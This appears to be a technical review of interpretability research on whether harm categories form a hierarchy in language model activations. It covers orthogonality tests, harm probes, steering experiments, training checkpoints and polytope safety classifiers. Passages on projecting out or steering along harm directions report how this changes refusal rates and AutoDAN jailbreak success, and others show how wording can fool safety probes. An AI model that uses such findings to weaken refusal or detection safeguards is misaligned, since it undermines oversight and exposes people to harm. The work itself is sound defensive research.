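Suppose the vector for "harmful" is 3g and the vector for "fraud" is 3g + 2f, where g and f are orthogonal vectors of length one. The step from harmful to fraud is 2f, which is orthogonal to the harmful vector, as the theorem requires, because (3g)·(2f) = 6(g·f) = 0. The fraud vector itself, which has length √13, or about 3.6, is not orthogonal to the harmful vector, since the angle between them is about 34°.

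If "malware" is 3g + 2m, with m orthogonal to g and f, then the cosine similarity between fraud and malware is 9/13, or 0.69, entirely because they share a parent. Their difference, 2f − 2m, has no component along g, so moving from fraud to malware leaves harmfulness unchanged. The theorem also covers longer chains. If "phishing" is 3g + 2f + q, with q orthogonal to the rest, then the step from fraud to phishing is orthogonal to the step from harmful to fraud.

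The theorem would fail if fraud were 2g + 2f. The step would then be −g + 2f, and its cosine with the harmful vector would be −0.45. The theorem therefore requires every kind of harm to contain the same amount of g. That makes sense for animals, because a cat is as much an animal as a dog, but few people would call false advertising as harmful as making weapons. If a model's activations encode severity, its harm concepts could form a hierarchy and still fail this test.

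The theory also predicts that the vectors for sibling categories form a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on) if the categories are mutually exclusive and the model can give them any combination of probabilities. Three such vectors could not lie on one line, because moving along the line could not raise the probability of one category while keeping the odds between the other two fixed. Under these assumptions, the 11 top categories of CatQA, the harm taxonomy described earlier, would be the corners of a ten-dimensional simplex. However, they are not mutually exclusive, since a phishing email that installs malware belongs to two of them.

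### The test on WordNet

Park, Choe and colleagues tested the theory with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They used the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. For each concept, they fitted a vector to 70% of its words with a covariance-corrected rule similar to Fisher's discriminant, then projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where 1 is the tip of the concept vector, these held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the held-out words also averaged about 0. The concept vectors therefore capture something the words of a concept have in common.

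They also calculated how adding the vector from plant to animal changes the odds between words. The log odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of a reptile word against a mammal word changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs still changed by a factor of three or more. These results follow directly from the unembedding vectors and do not depend on the text, so they don't show how the model uses these concepts when it writes.

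The orthogonality theorem predicts that each parent vector is orthogonal to the step from it to its child. The measured cosine between the two was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, and the results for verbs and for Llama-3-8B were similar.

### What random vectors reproduce

In d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B and 0.016 in the 4,096 of Llama-3.1-8B, so almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this as its main argument against the theory. It repeats the analysis with emotion words, with nonsense categories (one contains "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine") and with unembedding vectors from an untrained model. The resulting plots show much the same orthogonality and simplices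 as those for animals.

The objection holds for the simplices. Any small set of vectors forms a simplex unless one lies in the flat space spanned by the others, which almost never happens by chance in thousands of dimensions. But the theory also predicts that the words of each category cluster at that category's corner of the simplex. Kiho Park defended the result on this ground when replying to such criticism on LessWrong, but acknowledged that the words are somewhat dispersed in practice.

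Random vectors satisfy one version of the orthogonality theorem but not another. In high dimensions, a random parent is nearly orthogonal to the difference between two random children, so finding this for real concepts is weak evidence of a hierarchy. But if a random parent p and a random child c have the same length, the cosine between p and c − p is about −0.71, because c − p contains −p. Park, Choe and colleagues ran this control by giving each concept a randomly chosen parent, and the cosines moved far from zero, so high dimension alone cannot explain their main result.

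Nested word lists can explain this orthogonality, though. The LessWrong post gives an example with a vocabulary of six letters. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can turn the token vectors into orthogonal unit vectors. The example arbitrarily labels a, b and c "bleggs" and labels a a "lant" as well. The blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. The step between them is (2a − b − c)/3, and its dot product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. This meaningless hierarchy satisfies the theorem exactly, just because the child's words are among the parent's words. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately.

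The shuffled vectors in the WordNet test had the same problem. Although these vectors carried no meaning, the steps were still orthogonal to the parents when the researchers fitted each concept to all its words. The researchers therefore fitted parent and child to separately drawn samples of 70% of their words, so that the words used for the child were no longer all among those used for the parent. The cosines for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed close to zero. Kiho Park conceded that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and said the second version added them.

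The sampling control is the best evidence that the orthogonality reflects meaning, and the cosines between siblings also support this. Without shuffling, concepts close together in WordNet have similar vectors. Shuffling removes the similarity between siblings such as mammal and bird, but parents and children stay similar because their word lists overlap.

The dispute over emotions is less clear-cut. The LessWrong post argues that joy and sadness are opposites, so joy words should have negative components along the sadness vector, but its plot shows them spread around zero. Kiho Park estimated vectors for both emotions and found a cosine of 0.22 between them. Their shared parent concept, emotion, would produce a small positive cosine. A positive cosine also means that the two vectors do not point in opposite directions, so subtracting a sadness vector would not be a good way to steer a model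 towards joy.

### Co-occurrence as an explanation

Even if the geometry reflects meaning, it may not have developed because it helps the model reason about categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a very similar geometry from how often words appear near one another. They start from the observation that words co-occur less the further apart they are in WordNet, with a roughly exponential decay in the number of steps. They calculate what this implies for word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence statistics.

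Take a tree with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, flower and tree under plant, and bird and fish under animal. Suppose that the strength of co-occurrence is 1 for a word with itself and halves with every step. Bird and fish are two steps apart, so their value is 0.25, while bird and flower are four steps apart and get 0.0625. In word2vec, the inner products between the word vectors approximate this table of values. Its principal components, the orthogonal patterns that account for the most variation, are then:

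| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| All seven words with the same sign | 2.6 |
| Plants against animals | 1.5 |
| Flower against tree | 0.75 |
| Bird against fish | 0.75 |

The broad division comes before the fine ones, although the calculation does not use categories. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for binary trees of any depth if co-occurrence decreases with distance. They then compared the prediction with real vectors, using 15-word trees from WordNet and sampling up to 5,000 trees for each top word. The main components of both the word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the predicted components much better than they did after shuffling.

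Nava and Wyart also applied the parent-and-step test to vectors built only from their co-occurrence formula. The cosines were close to but not exactly zero, as they were for Gemma. Near-orthogonal steps are therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. The model could still use this geometry, even if it comes from co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out of their tests, and they have not extended the theory to the training of transformers.

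The same explanation could apply to harm. Texts about fraud probably mention stolen identities and scams together, and texts about malware have their own vocabulary. A tree of harm categories in the activations might reflect which topics people write about together, even if the model does not represent harmfulness itself.

### Whole names and inner layers

Unlike these tests, a harm probe reads a whole request rather than a single word, and usually from a middle layer. The theory offers little guidance on either difference. A model that is about to refuse may begin with "I" or "Sorry" whatever the type of harm, so the next word need not reveal the category. Whitening the vocabulary also applies only at the final layer, where the model compares λ with the unembedding vectors. Park, Choe and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an open question.

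In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies of longer names in the internal layers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their trees cover locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, with chains such as Cairo, Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa. For each level of each tree, they estimated a linear map from a child's activation to its parent's activation at a later layer. They ran the map backwards to get one concept vector per parent, and assigned each child to the parent whose vector had the largest inner product with the child's activation. They tested this on branches that they had not used to estimate the map. For locations, they estimated the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

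To check whether these vectors affect the model, they also changed the activations. For example, after "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for France, added the one for Germany, and counted the change as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Average" is a simpler method that uses the mean activation of a parent's children as the concept vector.

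| Domain | Correct parent, average | Correct parent, linear map | Prediction changed, average | Prediction changed, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41% | 68% | 42% | 67% |
| Research topics | 29% | 52% | 5% | 35% |
| People | 47% | 89% | 10% | 65% |
| Organisations | 35% | 93% | 7% | 57% |
| Organisms | 44% | 72% | 18% | 57% |

Averages do much worse on both measures, which matters because most harm directions are computed from averages over prompts. The gap between decoding and influence is largest in Qwen3-14B. On examples that all four models got right, the linear map found the correct parent for 80% of organisms in this model, but the intervention succeeded for only 12%.

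The predictions at different levels also do not always fit into one tree. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method predicted the wrong country, India, but the right region, Eastern Asia. For the dolphin, it predicted the right order, Cetacea, and then, incorrectly, fish. Sakata and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own subspace of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions and that the hierarchies inside these subspaces have similar structures. This supports the idea that internal layers encode hierarchies linearly, but it does not confirm the orthogonality theorem, because a linear map can take a child to its parent whatever the angle of the step between them. The percentages cover only examples for which the model could already name the parent, because Sakata and colleagues excluded the rest.

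### Trees that exist only in the prompt

Co-occurrence in the training data cannot explain a hierarchy that first appears in the prompt. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put small binary trees in the prompt, labelled the nodes with randomly assigned numbers, and asked the model for the shortest path between two nodes. The number 5 could be the parent of 3 in one tree and its child in the next. They tested three reasoning models and three ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

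Two linear probes were fitted to the activations at the node numbers in the model's answer, after these were reduced to ten principal components. One finds a projection B such that the distance ‖Bx − By‖ between two activations x and y matches the number of steps between their nodes. The other predicts a node's depth below the root. The distance probe's mean squared error was 0.40 at the best layer in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which solved 88.5% of the tasks, and 1.25 in the chat model of the same size, which solved 18%. The depth probe was weaker, with a correlation of about 0.37 in the reasoning model.

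A simpler explanation for the distance result may be that the probe relied on the nodes' positions in the written answer. Along a shortest path, the number of steps between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the answer, so a probe that used only position would be exactly right on the half of the tasks that ask for a single shortest path. Dawes and colleagues compared the probe with shuffled nodes, but this does not rule out reliance on position. Such reliance could also explain why the distance probe transferred well to deeper trees while the depth probe did not, and why the probes did worse when the model's answer was wrong.

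They then projected out the six-dimensional subspace they had found with the probes and had the model answer again. Accuracy on tasks that the reasoning model had originally solved fell by about as much as when they removed the top six principal components of its activations during reasoning. Removing the top six components of the node activations lowered accuracy slightly more. The probes' subspace therefore matters to the task, but so do other high-variance directions, and the experiment does not show that hierarchy is the reason.

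The results on more natural tasks were mixed. For school maths problems, Dawes and colleagues had a language model judge which reasoning steps depended on which, and treated those dependencies as the hierarchy. Removing the distance subspace lowered the 14-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy by 33.8 percentage points on problems it had solved, compared with 6.2 for a random subspace of equal size. In the reasoning model, accuracy fell by only 5.5 and 2.7 points respectively. On questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, removing the probe's subspace made about half of the correct answers wrong but corrected about a third of the wrong ones, so overall accuracy did not change.

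### What a harm hierarchy would have to show

For harm, the nested-list problem takes a simple form. Researchers may average the vectors of all the harm categories to get a general harm vector and then check whether the step to each category is orthogonal to it. Averaged over the categories, the product of the general vector with the steps is always exactly zero, whatever the vectors are, because the steps themselves average to zero. Compare 11 categories that really share a component, each equal to 3g plus 2 times a direction of its own, with 11 completely unrelated vectors of the same length:

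| Measurement | Shared component | Unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the step with the general vector | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the category left out of the general vector | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| Cosine between two categories | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cosine of a category with the general vector of the other ten | 0.81 | 0 |

Unlike the usual orthogonality test, the other three measurements can distinguish the two cases. The last measurement is the most useful in practice, because a general direction fitted without fraud prompts should still detect fraud.

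A high cosine between category directions can also come from how the directions are computed. Suppose researchers subtract the mean activation h of one set of harmless prompts from the mean of every harmful category. If all these means are orthogonal and equally long, each pair of category directions has a cosine of 0.5, just because both contain −h. Using a new sample of similar harmless prompts doesn't help, since its mean is nearly the same. To avoid this, each category needs harmless prompts on its own topic.

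Even a real shared component is evidence of only two levels, harm in general and its kinds. If the hierarchy is deeper, subcategories in the same category should also be more similar to each other than to those in other categories. For example, if phishing and identity theft are each 3g + 2f plus their own direction of length one, their cosine is 13/14, or 0.93. The cosine between phishing and a kind of malware, with a different category direction in place of f, is only 9/14, or 0.64. This gap should shrink to about zero if researchers randomly reassign the 55 CatQA subcategories to the 11 categories. If it does not, their method finds a hierarchy whether or not the taxonomy matches the activations.

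These comparisons concern only where the vectors lie. Showing that the model uses the hierarchy would require two steering results. Steering along g would have to make the model treat both fraud and malware requests as more harmful, without changing which kind of harm it classifies them as. Steering along f would have to make the model more likely to classify a harmful request as fraud, without changing how harmful it rates the request.

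## How harm categories are arranged in activations

One way to look for structure among kinds of harm is to fit a direction for each kind and compare the directions. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) did this for all 55 CatQA subcategories in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the directions were nearly parallel. Every subcategory was compared with the same small set of harmless prompts, which could by itself produce much of the similarity, so the result is weaker evidence for a single general concept of harm than it appears.

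### Fifty-five nearly parallel probes

Each probe is a logistic regression trained on ten questions from one subcategory, such as weapons or employment scams, and ten harmless Alpaca prompts. It uses every token of the prompt. Its input is the attention output, the term that attention adds to the residual stream, because this gave slightly higher average accuracy on held-out data than the residual stream itself (0.90 versus 0.89). Accuracy hardly differed between subcategories.

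These accuracies are based on very little data. Shah and colleagues set aside 10% for testing, which is two of 20 prompts. If they split the data by token rather than by prompt, the test tokens came from prompts that the probe had already seen in training.

The probes did much worse on prompts from other sources. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 probes into one classifier that takes their highest probability, and ran it on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65 for the attention output and 0.60 for the residual stream, where guessing would give 0.5. The classifier mostly labelled the maths problems as harmless and missed harmful prompts, especially in the early and late layers.

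The low rate of false alarms on maths problems suggests that the 55 probes mostly react to the same thing. If they were independent and each wrongly flagged 10% of maths problems, a classifier that takes their maximum would flag 99.7% of them. However, maths problems may also be so unlike the training prompts that none of the probes reacts.

The probes also have similar weights. Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition, which finds the orthogonal directions that account for most of the vectors' total squared length. In every layer but the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of that total. The vectors in Qwen2-7B were also close to one direction, but it accounted for a smaller share.

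The words that score highest on the probes suggest that this common direction is not simply harm. Shah and colleagues ranked the words in 300 text openings by probe score. The top ten for the weapon probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 share nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". The remaining word is "terrorism" for weapons and "hardware" for data theft.

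### New probes after the first direction is gone

Shah and colleagues then projected each probe's direction out of the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, and AUROC from 0.97 to 0.96. They conclude that a subcategory may take up more than one direction.

Llorente-Saguer's refitted probes did much worse, which seems to contradict this result, but the two experiments removed different directions. Llorente-Saguer projected out the difference between the class means, which largely guarantees that refitted probes will do much worse. Shah and colleagues projected out a trained weight vector, which can leave much of the mean difference in place. In the earlier two-dimensional example, projecting out the best detector leaves an AUROC of about 0.75 instead of 0.5. So we can't tell from either experiment how many directions the model uses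 for harm.

The 55 new probes were also similar to one another, with one component accounting for at least 84% in every layer. The subcategories share a difference from Alpaca that spans at least two directions.

### What the shared direction does to the model

If the model used these directions to recognise harmful requests, projecting the directions out should make it answer more such requests. Shah and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, using a safety classifier to judge the replies. They also measured the model's general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

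| Directions projected out | Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Qwen2-7B, safe replies | Qwen2-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| All 55 | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |
| The main shared direction | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |

Projecting out all 55 directions made two replies in a hundred safer. This effect is too small to be meaningful, and it gives no evidence that either model needs these directions to refuse.

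Steering had a larger effect. Subtracting the main direction from Llama's attention outputs, while keeping their norm constant, raised the share of safe replies to as much as 100% with a small loss on MMLU. It also reduced the success rate from 94% to 50% for AutoDAN, an attack that evolves a jailbreak over many rounds. In Qwen2-7B, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. Steering in Llama's residual stream brought no consistent improvement.

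Steering Llama's activations away from harmfulness made its replies safer, which is puzzling. Zhao and colleagues found that steering towards harmfulness makes a model refuse, so steering away from it should make refusals rarer. The direction may have more to do with producing harmful text than with judging a request, or strong steering may have disrupted the harmful answers. Shah and colleagues did not steer along random directions for comparison, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

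### How much a shared baseline can explain

To see what a share of 95% implies, suppose that each of n directions consists of a shared part of length c and its own part of length d, with all these parts at right angles. The inner product of a direction with itself is then c² + d², and with any other direction it is c². The n × n table of these inner products has one eigenvalue of n·c² + d², which belongs to the shared part, and n − 1 eigenvalues of d². These are the squared singular values, so the first component accounts for

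(n·c² + d²) / (n(c² + d²))

of the total. With n = 55 and d = 1, this gives:

| Shared length c | Cosine between two directions | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 96% |

With this many directions, the share nearly equals the cosine between any two of them. A share of 95% corresponds to a c of about 4.3 and an angle of about 18°.

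As the previous section showed, the shared part can come from the harmless baseline instead of from harm. Write μₖ for the mean activation of subcategory k, m for the average of all the μₖ, and h for the mean activation of the harmless prompts. The mean-difference direction for the subcategory is

μₖ − h = (m − h) + (μₖ − m)

The first bracket is the same for every subcategory, so c is roughly the distance from the average CatQA question to the average Alpaca prompt, and d is the distance of a subcategory from the CatQA average. The distance c reflects every difference between the two datasets, including sentence form, length and source as well as harm. A share of 95% therefore means CatQA is about four times as far from these Alpaca prompts as its subcategories are from their own average. Shah and colleagues used logistic regression rather than mean differences, so this decomposition is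 only approximate for their probes, but their probes also mix harm with the other differences between the datasets.

As a control, researchers could repeat the procedure with 55 harmless topics, such as gardening or train travel. They would write ten questions on each in the style of CatQA and fit each topic against the same ten Alpaca prompts. If one component again accounted for about 95%, the original figure would not be evidence of anything specific to harm.

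A better control is to give each category harmless prompts on its own topic. Park and colleagues built 100 matched pairs for each of the 11 main CatQA categories. In one pair, the harmful prompt requests a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless prompt requests the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. A large c in directions fitted on these pairs would have to come from something the harmful prompts share across categories. However, Park and colleagues used the directions for steering and do not report how similar they are to one another. Even a high similarity would be ambiguous, because the harmful prompts in these pairs are also the ones that are refused, so the shared part could be an early sign of refusal.

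Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to rule out the shared baseline in a different way. In Gemma-2-9B, they fitted one direction for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", which the model also refuses. They fitted both against the same factual questions, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75°. They then fitted a classifier directly between the two refused categories, without the factual questions, and it separated them perfectly in cross-validation. On the classifier's axis, harmful requests averaged +81, questions about the model −78, and the factual questions +3.

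This shows that the two categories differ, but not where their similarity comes from. If three groups of prompts sit at the corners of a triangle, a classifier trained on two of them will always separate those two and put the third in the middle. The cosine of 0.25 is less than the 0.5 that a shared baseline produced in the previous section's example, so a shared baseline could account for all of the similarity. The experiment also used only ten prompts per group to fit each direction, and questions about a system prompt are not a category of harm.

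How parallel the category directions look probably also depends on the token position where they are fitted. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions fitted at the last token of the request differ more between risk categories than refusal directions fitted at the end of the formatted prompt. A harmfulness probe fitted at the end of the prompt could therefore find one common direction because the model refuses different harms in the same way.

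### Seven categories over the course of training

It is hard to tell from a single finished model how much of the arrangement the model learned and how much was already in the prompts. To address this, an exploratory 2026 study of the open model OLMo 3 7B fitted the same directions at 39 checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model ranging from random initial weights to the finished chat model.

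The study covered seven BeaverTails categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, the researchers computed a direction at layer 15 by subtracting the mean activation of harmless Alpaca prompts from the mean activation of 1,000 harmful prompts, then tested it on about 150 other prompts. They also fitted a general harm direction on an equal mix of the seven categories.

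AUROC was already very high at the first checkpoint, when the weights were still random. A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, but it still turns different words into different vectors, so a linear probe can pick out words that are common in one set of prompts and rare in the other. To test whether this explained the high scores, the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words while keeping their meaning. In some categories, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum even with random weights, so some other cue must have survived the rewriting.

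Test sets with closely matched harmless prompts gave a more believable AUROC curve, which began near chance and mostly rose during training. The researchers compared harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with versions that kept the sentence structure but replaced the harmful content with benign content. When they used paraphrases of the harmless versions instead, so that the two groups again differed in form, AUROC was again high at early checkpoints. Differences in sentence form were therefore enough to make an untrained network appear to detect harm.

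The finished model also scored high on the rewritten prompts, so training added something the initial network lacked. A control with randomly swapped labels averaged 0.51 over 20 runs, as expected, but the scores varied more at later checkpoints. By then the activations are so well organised that a small accidental imbalance in the labels can produce a high or low score.

The directions for violence and non-violent crime were the closest to general harm, often along with those for financial crime and drug abuse. Discrimination was further away, hate speech was further still, and privacy was clearly the furthest. These differences mostly formed within about the first thousand training steps and then stayed stable.

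Each category makes up a seventh of the prompts used to fit the general direction, so some similarity between the two is guaranteed. Even seven unrelated vectors of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.38 with their average. The ranking of the categories by similarity is therefore more informative than the similarity values.

Comparing the categories directly gave a similar result. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster, privacy was furthest from it, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. Much of this arrangement was already present at step 0, when it can only reflect the words and form of the prompts or random features of the network. All seven categories also shared the Alpaca baseline. The similarities changed most between step 0 and step 100,000, so training did change the arrangement. But privacy was the outlier throughout,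 and the simplest explanation is that privacy requests are worded differently.

The directions themselves changed most during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example conversations. The change affected every category and largely persisted through later training. The researchers did not know how many training steps separated the two checkpoints, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. The privacy and hate speech directions moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction at this stage, which is consistent with the model learning to respond to different harms in the same way. However, some of the change during training is not specific to harm, because the mean activation for harmless prompts moved at the same points in training as the mean for harmful prompts.

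Steering the finished model also gave lopsided results. Without steering, the model refused 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Adding a direction from a late checkpoint could raise this to nearly 100%, but subtracting it lowered refusals only modestly. The researchers suggest that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal. Part of the asymmetry may also arise because refusals could rise by 69 percentage points but fall by only 31.

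Directions from the earliest checkpoints either made the finished model incoherent or, after rescaling, failed to control refusal reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards worked moderately well, and those taken after fine-tuning worked best. The early directions could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with a high AUROC, so detection accuracy alone poorly predicted whether a direction would control refusal.

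### Several boundaries instead of one direction

A single linear probe divides the activations with one flat boundary, which may not separate safe text from harms that lie in different directions. Suppose the activations (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9) are safe and (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) are unsafe. No straight line separates the two pairs, because the point halfway between the unsafe activations, (0.75, 0.75), lies on the segment between the safe ones. Two linear boundaries, one for each coordinate, can separate them if text counts as safe only when both coordinates are at most 1.

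Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, generalise this to K boundaries, which enclose a region called a polytope. Text is safe if

φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K

where f is a list of features computed from the activation by a small trained layer, φₖ is the direction of boundary k and ξₖ is its threshold. Training uses only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", yet different boundaries came to specialise in different kinds of harm.

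This is evidence that different kinds of harm occupy partly different regions, but the training method encourages this result. It assigns each unsafe example to one boundary and pushes the example over that boundary only. Examples on the same topic have similar activations, so they are likely to end up with the same boundary whether or not the model has a concept for that kind of harm. The polytope was also less accurate than an ordinary neural network with as many parameters, with test accuracy of 91.2% versus 97.3% in Llama2-7B, 90.8% versus 92.9% in Ministral-8B, and 84.0% versus 87.6% in Qwen2-1.5B.

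The number of boundaries a polytope needs to classify a harm category might show how many directions that category takes up. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate polytope for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories. In Qwen2-1.5B, with random starting directions, the best number of boundaries ranged from 5 to 25. For discrimination and violence, extra boundaries mostly duplicated existing ones and did not improve accuracy.

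They then described the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. In these features, two boundaries were best for 12 of the 14 categories in Qwen3.5-9B (one of the other two has no result), with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. In Qwen2-1.5B, two were best for 10 of the 14, but sometimes with lower accuracy. For child abuse, accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 93.1% for five boundaries with random starting directions.

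Uehara and colleagues see the result as a sign that each category has a simple, low-dimensional boundary. But their methods could not have selected a number below two, because their sweep with random starting directions began at two and the score they used to choose the number of clusters in the sparse features is defined only for two or more. The result is therefore compatible with a single direction per category, and it does not show whether the directions for different categories are related.

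They also replaced the flat boundaries with cones, which mark an activation as unsafe if it lies within a certain angle of an axis. At 90° a cone becomes a flat boundary. Child abuse and self-harm had angles of about 50°, while most categories were between 70° and 90°. In one model trained on all categories together, with 36 constraints, cones were 95.6% accurate and flat boundaries 94.0%. Uehara and colleagues attribute this gap to the flat boundaries' unequal scales, so it does not show that unsafe regions are curved. All these figures come from test prompts in the same dataset as the training prompts, where the OLMo study found that word choice alone can give very high scores.

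Additional directions can represent something other than a kind of harm. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) examines how activations in Llama 3 8B shift when the model learns to refuse jailbreaks. One dominant direction controls refusal, and several smaller ones represent features such as hypothetical narrative and role-playing. Requests for malware and for phishing emails can both be framed as stories, so these smaller directions apply across harm categories rather than marking subcategories of harm.

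### A tree, a cluster or one shared axis

Harm concepts can form a tree even when a single component dominates. Suppose each of the 55 subcategories has a general harm part of length 6, a part of length 1 that it shares with the other four subcategories in its category, and a part of length 1 of its own. The first component then accounts for 95% of the total. It still accounts for 95% if there are no category parts and each subcategory's own part has length √2. The two arrangements differ only in the remaining 5%, of which the next ten components hold 58% with a tree and 19% without one.

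In a related test, Shah and colleagues sorted the 55 weight vectors into clusters and compared the clusters with CatQA's categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The mean over 32 layers was 0.0003 and the highest value was 0.072, so on average the clusters matched the categories no better than chance.

This is only weak evidence against a tree, because each direction was fitted on only ten harmful questions. In the example with a tree, the squared distance between two subcategories is 2 if they are in the same category and 4 if they are not. If the small sample adds random noise of length 3 to every direction, the squared distances become 20 and 22, and a clustering algorithm could easily miss the difference. The shuffling test from the previous section would be more sensitive. CatQA's branches also overlap, so its tree may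 be the wrong one to look for.

The OLMo results look more like a cluster with outliers, but they come from seven categories without subcategories, so they could not have shown a deeper tree. The cluster may also come from vocabulary, since part of it existed before training.

The findings fit a single shared axis, with deviations by category, better than they fit a tree. The deviations are larger for some categories, such as privacy. The shared axis may not represent harm, because both the CatQA and the OLMo directions were fitted against Alpaca prompts, which differ from the harmful prompts in much more than harm. The evidence for the deviations is stronger than for the axis, since Zhao and colleagues also find that harm directions vary by category. But none of these studies shows that the directions branch as a hierarchy requires.

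## What it means for a probe to depend on the hierarchy

The claim that a harm probe depends on a hierarchy of harm concepts can mean three things. The first is that the activations for each kind of harm combine a general component with a specific one. The second is that the probe detects fraud or malware mainly through the general component. The third is that the model itself uses the general component when it judges or refuses a request.

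One of these claims can be true while another is false. The activations may form a hierarchy, but if the harmless training prompts sound as alarming as the harmful ones and contain as much of the general component, the probe learns to rely on the specific components, because only they separate the two classes. A probe may also rely on a general component that the model never uses. Similarly, phrase boundaries were easy to decode from BERT's final vectors but hardly affected its predictions.

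Comparing directions, as in the last two sections, tests only the geometry. Researchers have to change the probe or its training data to test the score, and change the model's activations while it runs to test the model.

### A worked example

Let g, a, b and c be orthogonal unit vectors, with the average harmless prompt at the origin. Category A lies at 3g + 2a, B at 3g + 2b, and C at g + 3c. All three contain the general component g, but C contains less of it.

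A mean-difference probe fitted on A and B points along their average, 3g + a + b. Dividing by the length of this vector, √11, gives the probe's weights. Each category's score then splits into a part that comes through g and a part that comes through a or b:

| Category | Score through g | Score through a or b | Total | Total after projecting g out of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.71 | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.60 |
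| B | 2.71 | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

So 82% of A's score and all of C's come through g. A threshold of 1.66, halfway between the harmless average and A's score, misses C. The probe depends on the general component most for the category it detects worst, so poor detection of a category doesn't show that the probe ignores the hierarchy.

The choice of measure also affects how poor the detection looks. Suppose the scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The AUROC for C against harmless prompts is then 0.98, and a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches 75% of C, but the halfway threshold catches only 0.6%. Judged by AUROC alone, the probe would appear to generalise to C, even though a filter with the halfway threshold would miss almost all of it. Privacy, which lay furthest from general harm in the OLMo study,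 may be a category like C.

One remedy is to give each category its own direction and threshold. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) does this in a system for steering models away from harmful output. For each category, it averages the activations of safe and unsafe examples and measures how much closer a new activation is to the unsafe average than to the safe one. It then calibrates this margin separately for each category on held-out examples. In the worked example, C's own direction gives C a score of 3.16, well above the harmless average. But the method needs examples of every category in advance. A linear probe can detect an unlabelled kind of harm only through what that harm shares with the labelled kinds.

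### Holding out one category

The natural test is therefore to train a probe on all but one category and test it on the one left out. If it works, the probe has learned something that the held-out category shares with the others. If it fails, the held-out category may contain little or none of the general component, or it may just be hard to detect. If a probe trained on the held-out category itself works, that rules out the last explanation.

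The categories may share something other than harm, though. CatQA's branches overlap, so the training data for a probe still includes financial fraud when the fraud branch is held out, and the probe could detect the held-out prompts through a component specific to fraud. To prevent this, researchers would have to remove overlapping prompts from the other categories too. The harmful prompts may also share a format that the harmless ones lack.

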